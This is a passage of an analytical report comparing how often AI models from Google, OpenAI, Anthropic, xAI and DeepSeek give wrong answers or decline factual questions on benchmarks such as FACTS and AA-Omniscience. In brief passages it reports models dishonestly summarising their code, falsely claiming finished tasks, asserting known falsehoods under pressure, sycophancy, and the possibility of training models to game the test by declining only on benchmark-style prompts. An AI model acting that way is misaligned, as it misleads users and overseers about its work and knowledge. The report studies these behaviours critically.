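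| Test and model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Declined, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% | 5% |
| Closed-book, Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 6% |
| Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% | 35% |
| Search, Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave about a third fewer wrong answers than its predecessor from memory and half as many with search, which benefits users. The gain came from more correct answers. Of the closed-book questions it did not answer correctly, Gemini 3 Pro declined about one in 17, hardly a larger share than its predecessor. With search, it declined a smaller share than its predecessor.

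Google's own models helped to build and grade the tests. For the closed-book set, Google collected questions that many users had shown interest in, favouring less common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each using search, and Google kept the questions whose answers Wikipedia supported. Google then discarded every question that any of five open-weight models answered correctly without search. Three people checked each remaining question and answer, which left 2,104 questions, half of them private. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the responses, which could favour Gemini models, but the rankings stayed the same when Cheng and colleagues added o3 and Grok 4 as graders.

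The way the search questions were selected probably favors the newer model. Google removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. For one part of the set, the question writers also confirmed that Gemini 1.5 failed the questions even with search. For another part, Google also removed questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. OpenAI's user-flagged prompts have the same bias. About two thirds of the 1,884 search questions went through only the Gemini 2.5 Flash filter, so the effect may be modest, but the 55% reduction is better read as an upper estimate.

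Google's post also highlighted the two tests on which Gemini had improved. But on FACTS Grounding, accuracy fell from 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, more than the margins of error of about two points would explain. On image questions, both models scored about 46%, and about 43% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses contradicted the image, common knowledge or the reference facts.

Google's model cards, the short documents that accompany its releases, contain little about overconfidence. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists results on reasoning, coding, tool use and long documents, but no test of factual errors or abstention. It reports that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam without tools rose from 37.5% to 44.4%, but omits the calibration error that the exam's leaderboard lists next to accuracy. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, and that card mentions hallucinations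 once, as a general weakness of such models. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* likewise refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card.

Google could publish such figures in its model cards. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists 16 cards for Gemini models that the company published or updated between February and early November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon. After Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, the journalist Werth, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, criticised the company for refusing to disclose how often the model hallucinates. Werth contrasted the company with Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish safety measurements in their system cards.

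### Other companies' models on FACTS

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models, and the closed-book results below include nine from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The test is an outside check on those companies' claims, although it comes from a competitor. The last two columns are again calculated from the published figures.

| Model, closed-book | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Declined, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
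|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 11.3% | 45.5% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.3% | 45.1% | 34.6% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.8% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2% | 29.9% | 36.9% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 19% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | 69.9% | 17% |

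GPT-5 did well by this measure. It answered about as many questions correctly as o3, but its share of wrong answers was ten percentage points lower, mostly because it declined to answer more often. OpenAI had claimed this kind of reduction in overconfidence, but its own SimpleQA figures showed a smaller one. GPT-5.1 then did worse than both models, with 45.5% of its answers wrong. The published tables do not give its reasoning effort setting, so a low setting could explain part of its loss of accuracy.

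Anthropic's newer models declined fewer questions than their predecessors, whereas GPT-5 declined more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined a share of questions 14 percentage points lower than Sonnet 4 did, and its extra attempts produced more right answers than wrong ones. Opus 4.5's share was 16 points lower than Opus 4.1's, but its accuracy fell by three points and its wrong answers rose by nearly 19. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives a score of about −4 for Opus 4.1 and about −25 for Opus 4.5.

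That comparison may not hold for other questions. Opus 4.5's SimpleQA scores in the *Nature* paper imply that it declined about a third of the questions, more than twice the share on FACTS. How often a model declines evidently depends on the questions, the settings or the wording of the request, so one test isn't enough to judge how cautious a release is in general.

A model that knows much more can give fewer wrong answers than a more cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45% of the closed-book questions and got 35% wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1.4% and got 22% wrong. Of the 15 models, only GPT-5 mini was wrong less often than Gemini 3 Pro, at about 16%, but it answered just 16% correctly. With one point for each correct answer, Gemini 3 Pro would outscore GPT-5 mini unless more than ten points were deducted for each error.

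The differences between the models narrow with search. Opus 4.5 answered 73.2% of the search questions correctly and declined 16.9%, so it got about 10% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got 12% wrong, GPT-5 13% and Grok 4 19%. Every model used Brave as its search engine, so differences in search products do not affect the comparison.

### Anthropic's net scores

Anthropic's system cards come closest to measuring overconfidence directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three closed-book tests in which graders marked each response correct, incorrect or uncertain. One test, 100Q-Hard, was Anthropic's own set of difficult questions written by people. The main result was the net score.

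By September 2026 Anthropic had reduced the three tests to one, the public part of AA-Omniscience. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the scale from −100 to 100. Mythos 5, released in June, scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error, and every other Claude model scored lower. Since correct, wrong and declined answers add up to 100%, Mythos 5.1 got between 57% and 78.5% of the questions right and at most 21.5% wrong. Anthropic shows the exact split in a chart.

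Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The net score barely changed, so the two increases must have been nearly equal. If the models otherwise know about the same amount, about half of Mythos 5.1's additional answers were right, and it would be worse than Mythos 5 for a user who loses three points for each error. Anthropic reports the change in the card's executive summary.

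The score is a limited guide to users' experience for two reasons. First, part of AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark, is public, and the model's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so its training data may include some of the questions. Second, Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations can use. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same model with stricter safety filters, and when a filter blocks a question, an older model may answer instead. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and AI research. In a separate test of behaviour, the fallback made the system slightly worse on several measures.

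That behavioural test covers a different kind of false statement. Two AI investigators each put every model through about 2,100 scenarios, and Anthropic scored the conversations for faults such as misreporting a file's contents or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Mythos 5.1 scored better on both of these faults than previous models did. The scores combine a fault's frequency and severity, so they can't be converted into error rates.

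Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK, another honesty test, than every Claude model since Mythos Preview. MASK establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write, when told to, that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the claims as false and considered them harmless. MASK therefore measures dishonesty about things the model knows, whereas an overconfident model does not know the answer.

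The card's remaining honesty tests check whether the model favours its own work and whether it copies answers. None covers questions with a false premise, such as why a scientist received a prize she never won. A model could do well on AA-Omniscience, where every question has a correct answer, and still invent a reason for the prize.

Anthropic has measured how honestly its models describe the code they have written. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of the June system card, gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the gap may reflect Sonnet's smaller size.

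Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's report on a 16-hour exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to research topics including bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, like its predecessors, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and called it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A closed-book test could not have revealed this, because there is no reference answer for how original an idea is.

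### xAI's claims for Grok 4.1

xAI made reduced hallucination one of the main claims for Grok 4.1. For xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the launch post from November of that year, the company sampled real queries from users who wanted information and added 500 biography questions from FActScore. It compared Grok 4.1 with Grok 4 Fast, both with reasoning off and web search on. According to its charts, the average share of false claims fell from about 12% to about 4% on the real queries and from about 10% to about 3% on the biographies.

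xAI counted both major and minor errors and averaged the percentages across responses, so a short answer weighs as much as a long one. Suppose one response makes two claims, one of them false, and another makes 18 claims, all true. The average of their error rates is 25%, although only one claim in 20 is false. Under either method a model can lower its rate by adding safe, obvious claims. OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 at least allowed readers to check for a change in length, because OpenAI also gave the number of correct claims per response, 7.2 for GPT-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3. xAI's post gives no such count and does not say how often either model declined.

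xAI ran its comparison with search on, and the FACTS Search results give no reason to think that its baseline, Grok 4 Fast, was unusually easy to beat under that condition, though the two tests may not have used the same settings. Grok 4 Fast was more cautious than Grok 4 on FACTS Search, declining 20.9% of the questions and getting about 12% wrong, while Grok 4 declined 5.4% and got about 19% wrong. Grok 4 Fast was much weaker on the closed-book FACTS questions, answering only 15.7% correctly, compared with 58.5% for Grok 4.

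xAI had specifically trained Grok 4.1 to make fewer factual errors on prompts that seek information, the same kind it then used for the test. The result is good evidence about such prompts with search available. It does not show whether Grok 4.1 recognises the limits of its own memory, and the post includes no closed-book test. The Decoder reported that Grok 4.1 had meanwhile drifted into sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An error count on neutral questions would miss false answers that a model gives because the user already believes them.

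Outsiders could not repeat the comparison at launch. Only xAI has the sampled queries, and VentureBeat noted that the company had not yet made Grok 4.1 available through its public API, which independent testers use to run large sets of questions. xAI released Grok 4.1 Fast through the API soon afterwards. VentureBeat reported xAI's claim that this version hallucinated half as often as Grok 4 Fast, a smaller reduction than xAI had claimed for Grok 4.1.

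### DeepSeek's claim for R1-0528

DeepSeek announced R1-0528, an update to R1, in May 2025 and said that hallucinations had fallen by about 45% to 50% in tasks such as rewriting, summarising and reading comprehension. In all three, the user supplies the text, and a hallucination is a statement in the response that the text does not support. A model can become more faithful to a supplied text without becoming more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. DeepSeek's claim therefore does not cover errors such as the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai.

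On SimpleQA, the only factual-recall test in DeepSeek's model card for R1-0528, accuracy fell slightly, from 30.1% for the original R1 to 27.8%. The new model may have declined questions that the original would have guessed at, which would be a good sign, or it may have known less. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the card, because it doesn't report how many answers were wrong and how many were declined.

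DeepSeek acknowledged in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model's world knowledge is narrower than that of the leading proprietary models. The report's main results table covers exams, mathematics, coding, search and tool use, but includes no closed-book test of facts. FACTS does not provide a closed-book result for DeepSeek either, because none of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested came from the company.

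### Who reports declined answers

Readers can work out how often a model gives a false answer only if the developer publishes enough information alongside its accuracy. The table compares the main documents.

| Developer and document | Factual measure | Declined answers shown separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, FACTS announcement | Accuracy | No |
| Google, FACTS technical paper | Accuracy and hedging rate | Yes |
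| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro card | None | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 card | Net score and breakdown of grades | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 post | Share of false claims, with search | No |
| DeepSeek, R1-0528 announcement and card | Relative reduction on supplied texts; SimpleQA accuracy | No |

OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for GPT-5 also let readers work out the declined share, but its later cards did not.

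How much a company disclosed was not a reliable guide to how well its model performed. Google's announcement omitted the share of questions that Gemini 3 Pro declined, but the model would have led the closed-book test even if each wrong answer had lost a point. It would have scored 54, compared with 28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 25 for both GPT-5 and Grok 4. Anthropic, which publishes a breakdown of its models' answers, used it in September 2026 to report that its newest model was giving more wrong answers than its predecessor.

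Developers could easily add the missing figures, since one that publishes accuracy on SimpleQA has normally counted the wrong and declined answers too. Google had Gemini 3 Pro's hedging rates within a month of the model's release and published them in the FACTS paper, but the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, two months later, gave no comparable figures for the new model.

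## Factual questions that allow a model to decline: the AA-Omniscience test and OpenAI's results

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis has published how often models give a wrong answer when they could have declined, a figure most developers leave out of their own reports. Its AA-Omniscience test is especially useful for judging OpenAI's models because OpenAI changed its own factual tests with almost every release after GPT-5. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test, although it changed the grader twice.

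### How the test works

Jackson and colleagues wanted to test facts that people need at work, not trivia. They chose 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. By their count, these domains account for 44% of US wages.

A software agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions. It took facts from authoritative sources such as official documentation, using the most recent version where possible, and turned them into questions with one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The agent then checked its drafts for faults. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also reworded or removed questions that made sense only to someone with the source open, including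 one about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

Finally, Jackson and colleagues ran the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. One example is which county contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court.

Models answer from memory, without search, tools or background documents. The prompt gives the topic and asks for the answer alone. It also tells the model to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that guesses is therefore disobeying an explicit instruction, which most benchmarks don't give. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer, but this prompt doesn't, so a model can't work out how sure it should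 be before it answers.

Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is about the heating value of coke, a fuel made from coal, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. Its instructions are strict in places, so a few answers marked incorrect are imprecise rather than false. For example, a model that gives the version number 1.5 when the reference is 1.5.0 is marked incorrect.

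These grades determine the accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score, using the formulas given earlier. Each model goes through the questions only once. Jackson and colleagues justified this by repeating the test ten times on a sample of models, which gave a standard deviation below 0.005 in the net score. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, because a single changed answer moves the published score by more than 0.005. It corresponds to less than half a point out of 100, so chance variation between runs can't explain any of the large changes in OpenAI's results.

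### Changes to the grader and the questions

The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows three breaks in the series.

| From | Questions | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| First half of 2026 | 6,000 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| August 2026 | 6,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| October 2026 (version 1.1) | 3,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna |

Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash, which forced the first change. Artificial Analysis (2026) chose to make the second, moving three of its tests to a single, more capable grader that it selected for its agreement with human judgement. It reported that the August update, which also revised another test, changed most models' scores on its Intelligence Index by less than a point.

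That is only limited reassurance, because AA-Omniscience made up 12% of the index at the time, and the hallucination rate only 4%. If nothing else in the index had moved, a model's hallucination rate could have changed by almost 25 points before its index score changed by one. A better grader is unlikely to cause a shift that large, but the index figures don't rule out a shift of several points. Comparisons between models marked by the same grader are therefore more reliable than comparisons across the whole series.

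Version 1.1 was a bigger change. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and says on its results page that most models scored lower because the easy questions were removed, not because the models had got worse.

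The change affects the three scores differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, and the testers then remove 30 easy questions that it had answered correctly. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 43%, and its net score from 40 to 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, none of which were removed. Removing easy questions alone would therefore leave hallucination rates almost unchanged, but the new and corrected questions could raise or lower them.

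A smaller test also makes the hallucination rate less precise, particularly for the most accurate models, because the rate is calculated only from questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model with 39% accuracy on the original 6,000 questions leaves about 3,660 of these. A model with 75% accuracy on 3,000 questions leaves only 750, which gives a rate of 50% a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points either way.

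### OpenAI's results from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

When Artificial Analysis launched the test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models, at 39%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released days before the test's launch, had a rate of 51%. Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5.1 came second on net score and was one of only three models to score above zero.

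After GPT-5.1's improvement, the rate went back up to about 81% for GPT-5.2 and reached 86% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort.

To find how often the models gave a wrong answer overall, one also needs their accuracy. Where Artificial Analysis highlighted the net score instead, the accuracy follows from it. With both figures written as fractions,

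accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate).

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard listed a net score of 43 for GPT-6 Astra at "xhigh" effort, one step below the maximum. Combined with the 51% rate, this gives an accuracy of (0.43 + 0.51) / 1.51, or about 62%. Astra's accuracy was four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Sol's was about 58%. Astra's net score at maximum effort was not among the top three entries, so it was at most 43. If it was 40, Astra's accuracy would be 60% and its wrong-answer share 20%, instead of 62% and 19%.

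GPT-5.1's net score must lie between zero and the leader's 4.8, so its accuracy must be between 34% and 37%. GPT-5.2's accuracy can't have been above 56%, because in April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at 57% and the next-best entries at 56%.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Declined or partially correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
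| GPT-5.1 (high) | 34–37% | 51% | 32–34% | 31–32% | 0 to 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | at most 56% | 81% | at least 35% | at least 8% | at most 21 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | about 58% | 92% | about 38% | about 3% | about 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | about 62% | 51% | about 19% | about 19% | about 43 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the hallucination rate rose by 11 points while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by 11. Wrong answers fell because Sol answered far more questions correctly, leaving about 42 in 100 without a correct answer, compared with 61 for GPT-5. But Sol almost never declined those remaining questions, which raised its hallucination rate. If it had declined them at GPT-5's rate, it would have given about 34 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 38.

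The next few releases look worse when GPT-5.1 is the baseline. Sol's accuracy was more than 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's, but it also gave more wrong answers, about 38 per 100 questions compared with 33. GPT-5.1 had declined or only partially answered nearly a third of the questions, whereas Sol answered almost all of them. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, since Sol gained more than four right answers for each extra wrong one. A user for whom a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good would still have been better off with GPT-5.1. Different graders scored the two models, so the gap of about five points in wrong answers is uncertain, but grading can't explain the 41-point gap in the hallucination rate.

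Both measures improved with GPT-6 Astra. The share of wrong answers halved, from about 38% for Sol to 19%. If Astra had kept Sol's hallucination rate of 92%, its higher accuracy would have lowered the share only to about 35%. The other 16 points came from Astra declining or giving a partial answer where Sol would have given a wrong one. This is the clearest evidence in the series that an OpenAI model became less overconfident, and the same grader marked both models.

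Artificial Analysis noted that Astra's lower rate did not come with a loss of accuracy, as it does for some models. The four-point rise in accuracy may understate how much more Astra knew, because a model that answers everything gets some answers right by luck, and Astra gave up many chances to guess correctly by declining.

Excluding partial answers, 44% of GPT-5's definite answers to these difficult questions were right, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about 76% for Astra. With a penalty of three points per error, Astra would score about the same as a model that declined every question, and all the earlier models in the table would score much lower. With a penalty of nine points, even Astra would score higher by declining every question.

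OpenAI's launch post gives far lower figures, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these probably concern the models' statements about their own capabilities, so they don't contradict these results. Fortune (2026) found that the figures had changed to 2% and 9.4% by late afternoon on launch day and that OpenAI kept revising them afterwards, so they are a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

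OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out after the switch to version 1.1, so its scores can't be added to the table. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the three best net scores on version 1.1, from 64 to 67, at different effort settings. High accuracy alone doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is as cautious as its predecessor, because a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly can have a net score from 50, if it answers all the others wrongly, to 75, if it declines them all.

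### GPT-5's 81% rate and OpenAI's claim

An 81% hallucination rate is compatible with OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, because they rest on different measurements made under different conditions.

OpenAI counted errors in all of a model's responses, mostly to ordinary requests and often with web search. AA-Omniscience's rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, on a difficult test without search. If a model lacks the right answer to five everyday questions in 100 and gives a wrong answer to 81% of those, it will be wrong on about four questions in 100, and its developer can truthfully report a low error rate. On a test where the same model lacks the answer to 61 questions in 100, the same 81% rate would make it wrong on about 49.

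OpenAI's claim was also a comparison with GPT-4o and o3. Jackson and colleagues discuss GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but give no hallucination rate for GPT-4o or o3, so the 81% rate, though high, could still be an improvement on those older models.

Other closed-book tests suggest that GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, which hardly ever declined to answer on them. When OpenAI ran SimpleQA, o3 gave a wrong answer to 100% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of declining, and GPT-5-thinking did so for 89%. Cheng and colleagues tested both models on the FACTS closed-book questions and found rates of 96% for o3 and 70% for GPT-5. The 81% that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience lies between its results on those two tests, so o3 would probably have scored above 90%.

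The comparison with GPT-4o is less favourable. When GPT-4o did not answer a SimpleQA question correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining 93% of the time. For GPT-5-main, the model that replaced it, the figure was 87%. OpenAI's claim of fewer errors was well supported for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, but on all three tests GPT-5 did not usually recognise when it did not know something.

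GPT-5.1 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience (about 33% compared with 49%) but far more on FACTS (45.5% compared with 31%). Different reasoning effort could explain part of this, as could different prompt wording, since AA-Omniscience explicitly invites models to decline. Still, GPT-5.1's caution on AA-Omniscience did not carry over to FACTS, another set of short factual questions, and GPT-6 Astra's might not either.

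### What could distort the scores

The test could favour OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 wrote the original questions and an OpenAI model has graded all the answers since August 2026. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might suit models of the same family. The effect can't have been overwhelming, because GPT-5 scored −10. It took the answers from the sources, so it did not need to know them to write the questions. Any bias would matter more for comparisons between developers than for comparisons between OpenAI's own releases.

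Artificial Analysis selected difficult questions with the help of models available in 2025, which probably favours newer models. This bias, which also affects OpenAI's user-flagged prompts, could exaggerate the rise in accuracy from 39% to 62%. It has less effect on whether a model declines when it lacks the answer.

More recent training data, by contrast, gave newer models little advantage on the original questions, because fewer than 2% concerned facts that first became public in 2025. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not hold for other languages or for local facts in other countries.

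Reasoning effort also changes the results, though adjacent settings tend to give similar ones. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 57% at "xhigh" and 56% at "high", while GPT-6 Astra's net score was one point better at "high" than at "xhigh". Wider differences in effort may matter more. Artificial Analysis mostly highlights new models' results at the highest settings, but OpenAI has said that its products are mostly used at low ones. The 51% for GPT-6 Astra may therefore not describe what a typical ChatGPT user gets. Artificial Analysis also tests some models before release with the developer's support, and those scores apply to the public product only if the developer releases the same version.

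Artificial Analysis released 10% of the original questions so that developers could test their own models, and kept the rest private. Releasing questions creates a risk of contamination, meaning that a model has seen test questions in training. At the launch of version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

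This shows that the public questions are a representative sample, which matters because Anthropic's system cards report results on the public part alone. It is only weak evidence that no model has trained on them, because the test's maker had just removed the old public set, and models released before then had had little chance to see the new one. An average over 86 models could also hide a single model that had trained on the questions. Keeping most of the questions private is a stronger protection, because memorising the public answers would raise a model's overall score only slightly.

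A developer can raise its score without seeing any of the questions, though, by training its models to decline on this kind of prompt. The test's prompt is public, and short questions about obscure facts are easy to produce in large numbers. The incentive to do this grew in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index and, according to VentureBeat, replaced popular tests that the leading models had mastered. The test's weight in the index was 12% in June and 15% by September.

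Penalising errors is meant to teach models to admit ignorance, and a model that learned from such training to do so everywhere would be less overconfident. The training would be a problem if the model admitted ignorance only when the question was short and explicitly allowed it to decline, because a user who asks for a summary of a legal case rarely adds that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply.

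GPT-6 Astra's results fit either explanation. A drop of 41 points in one release, with accuracy still rising, suggests that OpenAI deliberately changed how the model handles questions it can't answer. In OpenAI's comparison on conversations that users had flagged, Astra also made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the improvement probably extends beyond this kind of question. But OpenAI did not report how often Astra declined in those conversations, so Astra could have made fewer errors only because it knew more.

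## AA-Omniscience results for Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek

Months before GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate dropped sharply on AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 showed similar drops, and xAI's Grok 4.20 reached an even lower rate. All three declined to answer far more questions than their predecessors, without getting more right. Later models from Anthropic and xAI guessed more often again, while Google's guessed even less. DeepSeek's models have rarely declined to answer.

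### Which figures are comparable

Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard lists both accuracy and hallucination rate for most of the older models. For later releases, Artificial Analysis often highlights only the leading scores, so the missing measures are calculated with the formulas given earlier. A model outside the top three can't have a higher net score than the third-placed model, which limits how high its accuracy can be. In the tables below, the test column gives the version and the month of the figures. A dash marks a setting that Artificial Analysis does not name, or a value that can't be calculated from the known figures.

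The change of grader in August 2026 seems to have raised hallucination rates by about ten points. At Claude Fable 5's launch in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a net score of 40, and The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55%, which together imply 61% accuracy and 21% wrong answers. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same model at 65.4% accuracy and a 63.6% hallucination rate, which implies 22% wrong answers, almost the same share as in June. The new grader probably accepted some answers that the old one had marked as partial or declined, so a similar number of errors made up a larger share of the questions not marked correct.

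Claude Opus 5's rate also rose, from 50% in July to about 62% in August. Both models' launch figures came from pre-release tests, so late changes to the models may have contributed to the increases. Whatever the cause, rates from before August 2026 are a poor baseline for later ones, and the share of wrong answers is a steadier measure.

The published figures also contain errors and unclear labels. In March 2026 the leaderboard highlights listed Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 as having the lowest hallucination rates, at 0%. The underlying data has no accuracy or hallucination rate for either model, so the zeros almost certainly stand for missing values. Artificial Analysis had measured 48% for Opus 4.1 four months earlier. The underlying data also lists "Claude Opus 4.5" twice, at 60% with reasoning and 75% without, but only the links show which is which. The launch announcement by Jackson and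 colleagues gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a rate of 28% in one place and 26% in another.

### Google

| Release | Test | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | v1 (Mar 2026) | – | 24% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | v1 (Mar 2026) | – | 39% | 87% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 (Mar 2026) | high | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1 (Mar 2026) | – | 55% | 50% | 22% |
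| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 (Dec 2026) | high | at most 65% | 4% | 1–4% |

Gemini 3 Pro was 17 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cut wrong answers by 13 points. But when it did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer nine times in ten instead of declining, and so was no better than its predecessor in this respect. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 at launch, when only four of 40 models scored above zero, and attributed the model's lead mainly to accuracy. Google's figures on the FACTS closed-book test had shown the same pattern.

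Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro by declining to answer more often. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56 correctly and 40 wrongly, and declined or got partly right the other 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55 correctly and 22 wrongly, and declined or got partly right 22. Wrong answers fell by 18, while correct answers fell by less than one before rounding.

If Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined questions at random, it would have lost many right answers along with the wrong ones. Either it could tell which of its answers were doubtful, or it had learned enough new facts to replace the right answers it gave up. These totals are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, but users benefit either way.

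Google's smaller models did not all become more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the same leaderboard, had a hallucination rate of 82% and got 52% of all questions wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, run with reasoning, became clearly less cautious with its September 2025 update. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 29%, but its hallucination rate rose from 71% to 89% and the share of questions it got wrong rose from 53% to 64%.

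Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort have the two lowest hallucination rates on the December 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, with Argon's at 4%. The leaderboard's highlights don't include Argon's accuracy, but the net scores put an upper limit on it. Claude Fable 5.2 has the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Argon's net score is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy is therefore at most (0.64 + 0.04) / 1.04, or about 65%.

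Argon therefore declined, or only partly answered, at least a third of the questions. Its caution came with accuracy at least 14 percentage points below that of the leader, Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the same questions correctly. Google did not necessarily give up accuracy for that caution, because version 1.1 dropped the easy questions. Argon could know more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and still score lower on version 1.1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on version 1. Even at 55% accuracy, Argon would have a net score of 53.

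### Anthropic

| Release | Test | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | v1 (Nov 2025) | reasoning | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Opus 4.5 | v1 (Mar 2026) | reasoning | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | v1 (Mar 2026) | max | 46% | 61% | 33% |
| Opus 4.7 | v1 (Apr 2026) | max | 46% | 36% | 20% |
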